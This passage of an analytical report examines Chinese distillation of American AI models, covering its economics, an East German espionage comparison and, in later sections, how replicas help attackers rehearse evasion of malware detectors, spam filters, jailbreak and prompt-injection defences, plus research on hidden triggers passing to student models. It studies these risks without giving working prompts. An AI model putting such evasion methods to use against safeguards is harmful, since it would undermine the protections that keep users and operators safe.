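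The timing doesn't settle the question either. scaling01 found that on the Artificial Analysis index, the fastest-improving Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025, when several of the alleged campaigns were under way. But on Epoch AI's index, the gap between the two countries grew during 2025. scaling01 lists several explanations for the faster progress besides distillation. For example, followers know which directions work, and the Artificial Analysis index tests skills that respond well to reinforcement learning. The two Chinese companies that improved fastest may also just have been lucky.

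The apparent gap also depends on when American companies release their models. If they delay their best models for safety testing or legal reasons, Chinese models appear to catch up even if they are improving no faster than before. scaling01 thinks this is the most likely explanation for K3's apparent success.

The gap could soon widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as they face both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If that happens, the size of the gap alone won't show how much Chinese developers had depended on American models, because they would have lost access to chips at about the same time.

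## What economic advantage does a replica give?

The economic gain from copying a model is the difference between what a company earns with the replica and what it would have earned without it. Benchmark scores don't measure how much money a company makes or saves by copying, because it could earn a good profit from a cheap model that is months behind, or lose money on every customer with one that has nearly caught up.

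### A worked example

In its simplest form:

*Gain* = *D* + *R* − *A* − *T* − *S* − *P*

*D* is the money the company saves on data and research, and *R* is the extra revenue from launching sooner. The costs to subtract from these gains are access to the original model (*A*), training (*T*), serving the extra customers (*S*) and the expected penalty (*P*), which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.

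Access is the easiest of these to price. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for that model, so 100 billion would cost $4 million. At the $10 price of the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, they would cost $1 million. Customers also pay for the questions they send, at $8 per million tokens for Fable 5.2. They can pay less by sharing subscriptions, as US agencies say some Chinese companies did.

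Fine-tuning on the answers is cheap too. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Zhou (2026) says in *The Price of Intelligence* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so a model like K3 would need about 6 × 10²² operations to train on 100 billion tokens. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training would take about 43,000 chip-hours. At $8.99 an hour, a rental price Zhou gives for a recent Nvidia chip, it would cost under $400,000. Data cleaning, failed attempts and later reinforcement learning would cost much more.

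The company's saving on data depends on what it would otherwise have bought. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that Western developers distil from humans. Data suppliers such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. If one expert solution costs $100, $4 million buys 40,000 of them. The same money spent on 100 billion tokens of model output could buy 10 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Distillation is then cheaper if more than one answer in 250 is good enough to replace an expert's.

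The table completes the example with invented figures for a company that earns $10 million a month from its API.

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Data avoided (*D*) | 100,000 expert solutions at $100 each | +$10 million |
| Earlier revenue (*R*) | Launch three months sooner | +$30 million |
| Access (*A*) | 100 billion output tokens at $40 per million | −$4 million |
| Training (*T*) | Fine-tuning, data cleaning and failed attempts | −$5 million |
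| Serving (*S*) | A fifth of the extra revenue | −$6 million |
| Penalty (*P*) | None | $0 |
| Gain | | +$25 million |

Nearly all of this gain comes from launching three months sooner. Without that, the company would be only $1 million better off. The example leaves out savings on research, which could easily be the largest item. If distillation spared the company $50 million of experiments, the gain would triple. A saving of that size is plausible for a large developer if Epoch AI is right that distillation can cut the compute needed several times over.

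Companies caught distilling have so far faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. But in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). In the example, a 10% chance of losing $250 million would cancel the whole gain.

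### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the best-known figure for a cheap Chinese model, covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek multiplied the run's roughly 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Another company could repeat the run for that price only if it already had the design, the data, the code and the settings that worked. Just Security gives about the same figure as the cost of R1, but DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so R1 cost more.

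Finding a design that works usually costs more than the final training run. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

US agencies instead object that the figure omits the true cost of distilled data. Adding the price of access would hardly change the figure. Even if each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek contained 25,000 tokens, they would cost $150,000 in total at Fable 5.2's output price. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other providers, but the objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have paid to create equally good data without an American model.

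The $5.6 million is also hard to compare with American budgets. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024. That is over 3,000 times DeepSeek's figure, but that money covered several years of experiments and many models. Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, offers a more believable comparison in which leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as foreign ones. Distillation, smaller training runs and better engineering could each explain part of that difference.

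### Does copying explain the low prices?

A company that has spent less on development can afford to charge less. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Claude Sonnet 5. Liu quotes a Los Angeles entrepreneur who finds GLM-5.2 as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work.

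DeepSeek's pricing shows how savings on development might reach customers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the API business aims to earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months. Zhou points out that the equipment lasts about five years, so it should bring in about six times its cost, which implies a gross margin of about 83%. The reported margin for the first seven months of 2026 was 82.9%. Research and salaries have to be paid for out of this margin, so a company that had copied some of its research could accept a smaller margin and charge less.

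But much of the price difference seems to have other causes. DeepSeek cut prices in September after a redesign let its new model hold stored text in a quarter of the fast memory the previous generation used. DeepSeek could hardly have learned that redesign from Claude's answers. Xiaomi, which is not among the six companies the US agencies accused, cut some of its prices by up to 99% in May.

Moonshot, one of the six, competes more on performance than on price. Zhou estimates from a distributor's test that K3 costs about $17.70 in chip rental to process a million input tokens and write a million output tokens. Moonshot's real costs will differ, but even if it did distil Claude, it has to pay to run an enormous model.

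### How many customers have switched?

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) says it processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, up from 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025. The table combines figures from 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's findings; 凤凰网's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article; and Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an investor's essay.

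| On OpenRouter | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per million paid tokens | $0.88 in early January 2026 | $0.14 in late November 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Open models' share of all tokens | About 20% in early 2025 | Over 50% in February 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Share of coding spending that went to Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek | About 4% in early December 2025 | 34% in the week of 9 November 2026 | 凤凰网 |
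| Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens used by US companies | Under 10% at the start of 2025 | Over 60% in mid-2026 | Foundation Capital |

Seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and together they account for 83% of the tokens that such models process there.

These figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. As Epoch AI notes, most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. In August eight of the ten most used models were Chinese, but Liu reports that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task.

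AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, account for much of the difference. They reread the same files many times, so they use many cheap tokens. In November they accounted for 79% of tokens on OpenRouter but only 54% of spending. The 34% share of coding spending is therefore the most informative figure in the table, because it measures dollars rather than tokens in a market that matters a great deal to Anthropic and OpenAI.

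Not all of the fall in the average price comes from providers cutting their prices. OpenRouter attributes 28% of it to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to the reuse of stored input, which providers charge much less for.

### Who else gains from open weights

The accused companies publish the weights of many of their models, so other developers can use any ability these models gained from Claude or GPT. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes the result as a detour for American companies, which may not train competing models on Claude's or GPT's answers but may train them on the answers of a Chinese open-weight model that allegedly learned from Claude or GPT.

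Thinking Machines, an American developer, pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then began the fine-tuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Many smaller companies start directly from Chinese models' weights. Sequoia cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. These figures are striking, even though Sequoia has a reason to stress this dependence, since it invests in companies that would like cheap, legal access to American models' answers.

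Fedasiuk says developers choose Qwen or Kimi because the models are free, easy to fine-tune, cheap to serve and permissively licensed. Firms that have never trained a model then benefit too. CNA's *China's cheaper AI tokens a double-edged sword for Asian businesses* (June 2026) reported that Chinese models were becoming attractive to businesses across Asia, although experts warned that price was only part of the decision.

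The company that copied the model may receive little of this money. Anyone with enough chips can run its open weights and sell access without paying for the original development. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain from openness. They found that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs, so developers must be counting on longer-term benefits. A developer might hope that customers who build on its free model will later pay for its services.

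Wide adoption could be worth more to China as a whole than the developers' profits, because foreign companies that build on Qwen come to rely on its next version. That reliance is limited, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever happens in China, and can switch to an American or European model if a good enough one appears.

### What the original developer loses

American developers spend billions on training and try to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees. Just Security argues that they can do so only if their models' abilities remain exclusive, and that Chinese companies that extract those abilities and give them away are in effect subsidising the world's AI users at American expense. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, warns that distillation could weaken the commercial incentive to invest in frontier AI. ASIS International reports that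 the White House memorandum of April 2026 raises a similar concern.

Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategy, applied the argument to open models in general, saying they would lead to "full AI communism". *Open-source communism*, by continuouswritting, summarises him as arguing that open models as good as the leading companies' own would destroy those companies' business and make it harder for them to raise capital. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* replies that the internet also needed enormous investment, in cables and data centres, while free software such as Linux destroyed proprietary rivals' profits and expanded competition.

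There appears to be no published estimate of how much distillation has cost OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A good estimate would count only the sales they would otherwise have made. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it loses no permitted sales when a customer there uses a replica. Many customers elsewhere would have bought less at the old prices. Paid use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold between January and November 2026, while spending grew 8.4-fold. Some of the cheap tokens surely replaced expensive ones, but much of the new use probably happened only because prices were low.

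An estimate would also have to separate the effect of copying from that of ordinary competition. If Z.AI would have built a slightly worse model without distillation, the only customers Anthropic lost because of copying are those who would not have switched to the worse model.

The closest research covers economic espionage in general. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) tracked US firms' finances before and after 164 publicly known incidents. Successful espionage cut the victims' revenue and research spending by about 40% within five years.

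The study also examined failed attempts, to check whether the spying caused the decline. In one, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets for a Japanese competitor, but police arrested him before he could deliver them. Firms where the spying failed suffered no similar decline, which makes it less likely that spies simply choose companies that are about to do badly.

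The 40% figure should not be applied to Anthropic or OpenAI. Kao and Tadepalli found the greatest losses in industries that spend relatively little on research, where one established technology can support a business for years. Frontier AI is nearly the opposite, since developers replace their own models every few months. Distillation also gives a rival part of a model's ability but not the trade secrets behind it. Theft of training methods or unreleased weights would be closer to the cases in the study.

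Kao and Tadepalli also found that espionage can harm the victim without giving the spy an equal gain. Exports from the targeted American industries fell by 40% over ten years, but there was no sign that China had gained a larger share of the world market. The export figures are less certain than those for individual firms, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the espionage had failed.

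So far the most visible effect of Chinese competition on American AI developers has been lower prices. Liu reports that OpenAI decided to cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic abandoned plans to raise the price of Sonnet 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic Reveal Cheaper AI Models* (Turner, 2026) reports that in September both companies released models that cost about 50% less than earlier versions. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than its predecessor. Lower running costs and competition between the American companies probably also contributed to the lower prices.

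The price cuts save users as much on existing purchases as they cost developers. Users also gain because they can now afford to have models do more work. For a government that cares about its whole economy, these gains offset some of the developers' losses, and perhaps all of them.

Being copied hasn't stopped American companies from investing. In April 2026, two months after the major accusations, Epoch AI described an American boom in data-centre construction larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses were still growing, even as they lost share on OpenRouter. Investors might have spent even more if nobody could copy the results, and the damage in Kao and Tadepalli's cases took years to develop. But the scale of current investment counts against the claim that distillation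 is already destroying the incentive to build frontier models.

### East Germany's spies

An older case offers a better measure of what a country gains from stealing technology. From 1970 to 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of the technical information its informants sent from the West. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall, and Glitz and Meyersson used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) to estimate how much the spying helped the East German economy.

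They used the Stasi's keywords to match 151,627 pieces of information to 16 industries. Then they asked whether industries that received more information, relative to their output, caught up faster with the same industries in West Germany. They compared total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

Without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as a gain of about 15% over the level without spying, and estimates the benefit at roughly €10 billion a year.

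*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail but estimates a smaller effect, worth about €4.6 billion in 1988. Computers and electronics were the Stasi's main target. In 1989 West German productivity in that sector was 416% higher than East German, and without espionage it would have been 562% higher. The gap had still grown from 376% in 1972, so espionage slowed East Germany's relative decline in this fast-moving industry but did not reverse it.

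Only a few reports made much difference. Of the items the Stasi assessed, the 2.8% it rated "very valuable" had by far the largest effect on productivity. The benefit was greatest in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany, presumably because engineers there understood what they had received.

Stolen information also seems to have replaced domestic research. Industries that received more of it later filed fewer patents in East Germany, while patenting in West Germany didn't change. By the 2017 estimates, if East Germany had not spied, its own extra research would have made up for about a quarter of the lost productivity.

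In *Out of Sight*, the historian Zatlin studied one of East Germany's most capable spies and concluded that the Stasi wasted considerable time and resources on his case. The programme could still have paid for itself through a few excellent finds, even if most of its effort was wasted.

Two of these findings probably apply to AI. Chinese developers are close to the frontier, so they are well placed to use what they take. The number of exchanges or tokens a company collects is also a poor measure of its gain, because a small set of excellent reasoning examples may be worth more than millions of routine answers.

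The comparison is weaker in other respects. East Germany had a planned economy under a trade embargo, with few legal ways to obtain Western technology, while Chinese developers can read published research and download open models. Stasi informants mostly supplied technical documents, which are more like stolen training methods than distilled answers. West German industry suffered no measurable harm, but it hardly competed with East German industry for customers, whereas American and Chinese AI companies do compete. The study is therefore not evidence that copying is harmless to the original developer.

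It is harder to say whether copying is crowding out Chinese AI research in the same way. DeepSeek and others have published important methods of their own, which suggests that they are still investing heavily in research. Copying is more likely to be crowding out China's undeveloped industry for expert-written training data. Interconnected reports that one Chinese team tried local suppliers and found their work too poor to use. Cheap answers from Claude would give developers less reason to pay such suppliers while their work improved. Interconnected expects the industry to grow if distillation becomes impossible, because it is easy to enter and there would be demand. In that case, the crowding out would be fairly quick to reverse.

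## What can a replica reveal about how a defensive system behaves?

A replica of the model inside a malware detector or misuse filter can be useful to an adversary who never sells access to it, because some inputs that make the replica fail also make the original fail. In published experiments, the share of inputs that carry over from the replica to the original ranges from almost none to more than 90%.

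### Fewer live attempts

An attacker who tries out ideas on a live defensive system may alert its owner. If the owner has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, regardless of what happened before, the chance that *n* attempts all go unnoticed is 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three attempts and 36% for 20.

With a surrogate, the attacker could test 10,000 ideas privately overnight and try only the successful ones on the real system. How many live attempts this saves depends on the transfer rate *t*, which is the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the original. One success takes an average of 1/*t* live attempts.

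| Transfer rate | Average live attempts for one success | Chance that this many go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 95% |
| 33% | 3 | 86% |
| 20% | 5 | 77% |
| 10% | 10 | 60% |
| 5% | 20 | 36% |

An attacker without a surrogate might succeed once in 20 live attempts. In that case, a surrogate with a 5% transfer rate would be useless, and one with a 10% rate would only halve the number of attempts needed.

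The attacker also has to query the original to build the surrogate, but those queries can look harmless. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that try to detect copying by examining the questions a customer sends. When the attacker used a fixed collection of ordinary questions, the programs could hardly distinguish them from normal traffic.

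### Why models fail together

Two models can share a weakness even if different people built them. For example, two spam filters trained on similar office mail may both treat messages about invoices as genuine, because most of the invoice messages in that mail were. Spam that gets past one filter for that reason will probably get past the other.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that this lets an outsider fool a model without knowing anything about its design. They targeted a handwritten-digit classifier they had created through an online service, MetaMind, which hid the model's workings and returned only the digit the model recognised in each image. The researchers wrote 100 digits by hand, generated variations on them, and trained a substitute on the labels the classifier gave to about 6,400 images.

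The substitute read only 67% of digits correctly, compared with 95% for the original. But when the researchers altered 10,000 test images, using the substitute to guide the changes, the original misread up to 79% of them. A second substitute, which they started from 150 standard test images, was 81% accurate and raised the original's misreadings to as much as 84%.

Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google did no better. After only 800 queries to each, the researchers could alter images so that Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of them and Google's 89%. All three services misclassified only 5 to 8% of ordinary images, so the alterations caused nearly all of the errors.

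A surrogate needs to be sensitive to the same things as the original, but it evidently doesn't have to be accurate. In a further test with traffic signs, a surrogate that was 60% accurate worked at least as well for this purpose as two that were 71% accurate.

Papernot and colleagues checked this by asking, for each pixel, whether brightening it would push a model towards a mistake. If the original and the substitute were unrelated, the share of images where this happened in both would be close to the product of the two models' separate shares. They measured the departure from this with a standard statistical test, which gave 596 for random data and over 61,000 for every substitute. The models agreed most about the centre of the image, where the digits are, and agreement grew as the substitute trained. An alteration that combines many such small pushes therefore tends to mislead both models.

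Altered images also transfer better when the substitute shares the original's design. The original misread 76% of the altered images when the designs matched, 61 to 66% when the substitute had another design suited to images, and 43 to 54% when it lacked the usual layers for processing images. A different design did not prevent transfer, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that errors carry over even between models that use different learning techniques.

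The owner of the original model can make attacks designed on a replica less likely to work by training the original to resist altered inputs. When Papernot and colleagues trained an original on strongly altered images of digits, images designed on a replica fooled it only 1.3% of the time. When they trained it on weakly altered images, the figure was 39%. Preparing a model for altered digits is probably easier than preparing it for every way someone might rewrite an email or a program.

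### Copies of commercial translators

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, tried the same idea on commercial products. They trained replicas of Google's, Bing's and Systran's English-to-German services on the services' translations of about 4.5 million sentences. They estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. On news articles, each replica scored within 0.6 points of its original on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference text.

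The researchers then looked for small changes to a sentence that made the replicas reverse the meaning of a word in the translation, and for nonsense that the replicas translated into a malicious or vulgar sentence. They found such failures for 77 to 91% of the sentences they tried on the replicas, but most of these failures did not occur on the real services.

| Service | Match between the replica's translations and the service's (BLEU) | Reversed words that carried over | Malicious translations that carried over |
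|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 65.6 | 22% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 67.7 | 12% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 69.0 | 23% | 11% |

These rates are far below those Papernot and colleagues reported, partly because the test was harder. Wallace and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the real service made one particular mistake, while Papernot's team counted any wrong digit.

Some failures would have carried over without a replica. Of the failures found with a translation model that had not been trained on Google's output, 8.8% also worked on Google, about half the replica's rate. With the 5% chance of detection per attempt assumed earlier, the replica would cut the average number of live attempts needed from about 11 to six, and the chance of alerting Google from 43% to 26%.

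The replica had a bigger advantage in a simulation where Wallace and colleagues owned both models. There, 38% of failures carried over from a replica to its original, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

The replicas also resembled their originals more than the earlier experiments with clothing pictures would suggest. In another simulation, two translation models with the same design and training data, but different random starting values, scored 62.1 BLEU against each other, while replicas scored up to 70.5 against their originals. But a close match on ordinary sentences didn't guarantee a high transfer rate. Systran's replica was the closest of the three commercial copies, yet it had the lowest transfer rate for malicious translations.

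### Two security products

In 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security used a replica to attack Proofpoint's email filter, which attached its scores to the emails it processed. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that an outsider could collect these scores, use them to build a replica and learn from it how to write malicious emails that would score well. The researchers got such emails past the live system, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*.

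Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says the scores attached to emails were interim results that the product did not use directly to block spam, or use at all to detect malware. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time, so there was no single fixed model to copy. Customers could also turn off the feature that attached the scores.

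Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and it acknowledged that every version of the email product was affected. But Proofpoint was right that a replica can reveal only so much, because the researchers had copied one part of the system and an attacker needs to get past all of it. Neither Proofpoint nor NIST says how often attacks that worked on the replica also worked on the real product, so it is hard to tell how much the replica helped.

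In the same year, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, of the Australian company Skylight Cyber, fooled Cylance's malware detector without needing a replica. They analysed the product itself and found that it relied too heavily on certain features of a file, so a simple change to malicious files made it accept them as safe. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes them as saying that this worked for all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

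Cylance disputed how serious the bypass was. In its own tests, the bypass worked 50% of the time, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components. Within three days of the disclosure, the company had fixed the version that scores files in the cloud. It added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

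The CERT Coordination Center, a security team sponsored by the US government, expected the patch to stop this technique but not to fix the underlying weakness. It thought an attacker could almost certainly still deceive the model through the remaining features. It advised other developers to keep using traditional detection methods alongside machine learning.

The Cylance case is a better guide to what someone could do with stolen weights than with a distilled copy. The researchers studied the real detector, so they did not have to rely on a surrogate having the same weaknesses.

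Other security products have had similar problems. PromptRiskDB lists successful tests against an anti-malware model from Kaspersky and a Palo Alto Networks model for detecting malicious web traffic. But researchers ran these tests, and criminals or spies may prefer other methods. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) warns that academic attacks on AI models often ignore operational conditions and may fail in real life. For an intruder who already has access to a network, tampering with the software or data around a model is often more practical than finding an input that fools it.

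### Rehearsing against today's language models

Today's language models, unlike digit readers and spam filters, are trained to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets around this training.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 known jailbreak prompts. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 ordinary prompts internally, by checking whether each prompt had the same nearest neighbours in both models. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

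The researchers then used distillation to make models more similar. They trained three student models on teacher models' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. For one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

Angell and colleagues never sent the teachers a harmful request, so a provider that watched only for such requests would have missed the copying. However, they tested only open-weight teachers with at most 27 billion parameters, and no closed commercial models. Distillation also made almost no difference when the teacher and student came from the same family, perhaps because they were already similar.

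Liu and colleagues compared six copying methods and found that a student model can acquire its teacher's skills without giving similar answers. The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the student was one with 8 billion. They measured fidelity by scoring how closely the student's answers to open-ended questions resembled the teacher's, where 0 means about as alike as unrelated texts and 1 means identical.

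Two of the methods produced students with almost the same average accuracy, about 61%, but one had a fidelity score of 0.34 and the other 0.07, probably because the second method kept only the teacher's final answers. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, fidelity fell for three of the four methods they tested, even though two of the three resulting students were at least as accurate as before.

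Those scores measure general resemblance, but an adversary studying a defensive system needs to know whether the replica makes the same mistakes as the original. Replicas are a particularly poor guide to what the original refuses. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, spent about $12 copying Meditron-7B, a medical model, using 25,000 of its answers to ordinary medical questions. The copy learned to answer medical questions much as Meditron-7B did, but it gave unsafe answers to 86% of a set of dangerous requests, compared with 66% for Meditron-7B and 46% for the copy's base model before training.

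The student and teacher must therefore have behaved differently on at least 20% of those requests. The set had only 50 hand-written prompts, and the teacher itself was far from safe, but the result suggests that a replica trained only on helpful answers is unreliable for predicting what the original will refuse. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by also training their students on refusals.

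A surrogate with weak safeguards is especially unhelpful if the original has strong ones. Several research teams have measured this with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that, in a large public competition, none of the injections that worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same injections succeeded 25 to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

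Attacks transfer much better in the other direction. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that injections that worked on GPT-5 carried over to other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. This is probably because only an attack on some fundamental weakness can beat a well-defended model, while a simple trick may be enough for a weaker one.

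Open-weight surrogates are sometimes useful against closed models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that 28 of 40 jailbreaks developed on one open model also worked on GPT-5, although Claude models refused most of them. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found strong transfer between current frontier models, including to one in the GPT-6 series.

The researchers did not distil any of these surrogates from the models they attacked. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that distillation would raise the transfer rate, but there appears to be no public measurement of how much for a current closed model. An adversary starting from a rate of about 1%, as with Qwen and Claude, would need a very large increase before rehearsing on a replica saved many live attempts.

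### Traits that students inherit

A student model can pick up a teacher's habits from text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model was told to be obsessed with cats and then continued lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those lists sometimes showed a preference for cats as well.

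*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) says that this happens only when the teacher and student share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model. The effect would be useful to a scout if it happened in every distillation, because ordinary answers would then carry the original's hidden tendencies into the surrogate.

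Research on the mechanism helps to explain this. Instructing the teacher to love cats has almost the same effect as adding a particular list of numbers to its internal calculations, and the student learns to add a similar list during fine-tuning. In a model with a different base, the same numbers would presumably have a different effect.

A Chinese developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers doesn't have Claude's base model, so its model probably acquires few of Claude's traits. An adversary would have a better chance of copying the traits of a system built on an open-weight model, since it could start from the same weights.

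Even then, the surrogate might be misleading. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models can become more inclined towards a related trait as well as their teacher's own. Someone who noticed an odd preference in the surrogate couldn't be sure the original had exactly the same one.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so those results can't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA.

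Deliberately planted traits can be more durable. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that a hidden trigger in a teacher model can pass to its student models, even when they train on subjects that the person who planted it did not anticipate.

### A distilled surrogate or the exact weights?

Someone with the original's weights avoids these problems, because the stolen copy makes the same mistakes. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the thief can measure how often an input works by running it 1,000 times on the copy. If it works 400 times, a live attempt should have about a 40% chance of getting past the model.

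Distillation can't offer the same certainty. As Jagielski and Papernot point out, it trains a copy to give the right answers without requiring it to reach them the way the original does.

Exact access doesn't guarantee that the thief will find the weaknesses, though. When Papernot and colleagues trained a model on slightly altered images, images designed directly on that model fooled it only 10% of the time, compared with 39% for images designed on a substitute. The training hadn't removed the weaknesses, but it had made them harder to find by a simple search of the original model. A thief could get around this by querying the stolen model without limit to train substitutes.

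Angell and colleagues recommend filters that are separate from the model, because distillation can expose weaknesses in safeguards that developers train into it. Neither kind of replica includes such filters.

Stolen weights can also remain useful after the owner releases a new version. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Not every attack developed on a stolen older model would work on the new one, but the success rate could still be well above that of attacks developed on a surrogate distilled from the new model into a different base.

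## Would such insight reach the systems Western defenders actually use?

An adversary can learn about a Western defence from a replica of GPT or Claude only if that defence runs on the same model, and only to the extent that the model itself determines what the defence does. American officials and companies have been fairly open about which models they use but have disclosed much less about what they add to them.

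### The models in service

The Pentagon's main AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three may handle sensitive unclassified information. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for its version of ChatGPT.

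In September a senior official said that 1.7 million of the Department of War's 3 million personnel had used the GenAI.mil portal and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The official also said frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will supply AI for those networks, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It says the tools will help combine data and support decisions, but that description is too vague to show how they will be used.

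The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is closer to combat. It combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. The officials did not say how much of this work the language models do, as opposed to Maven's other software.

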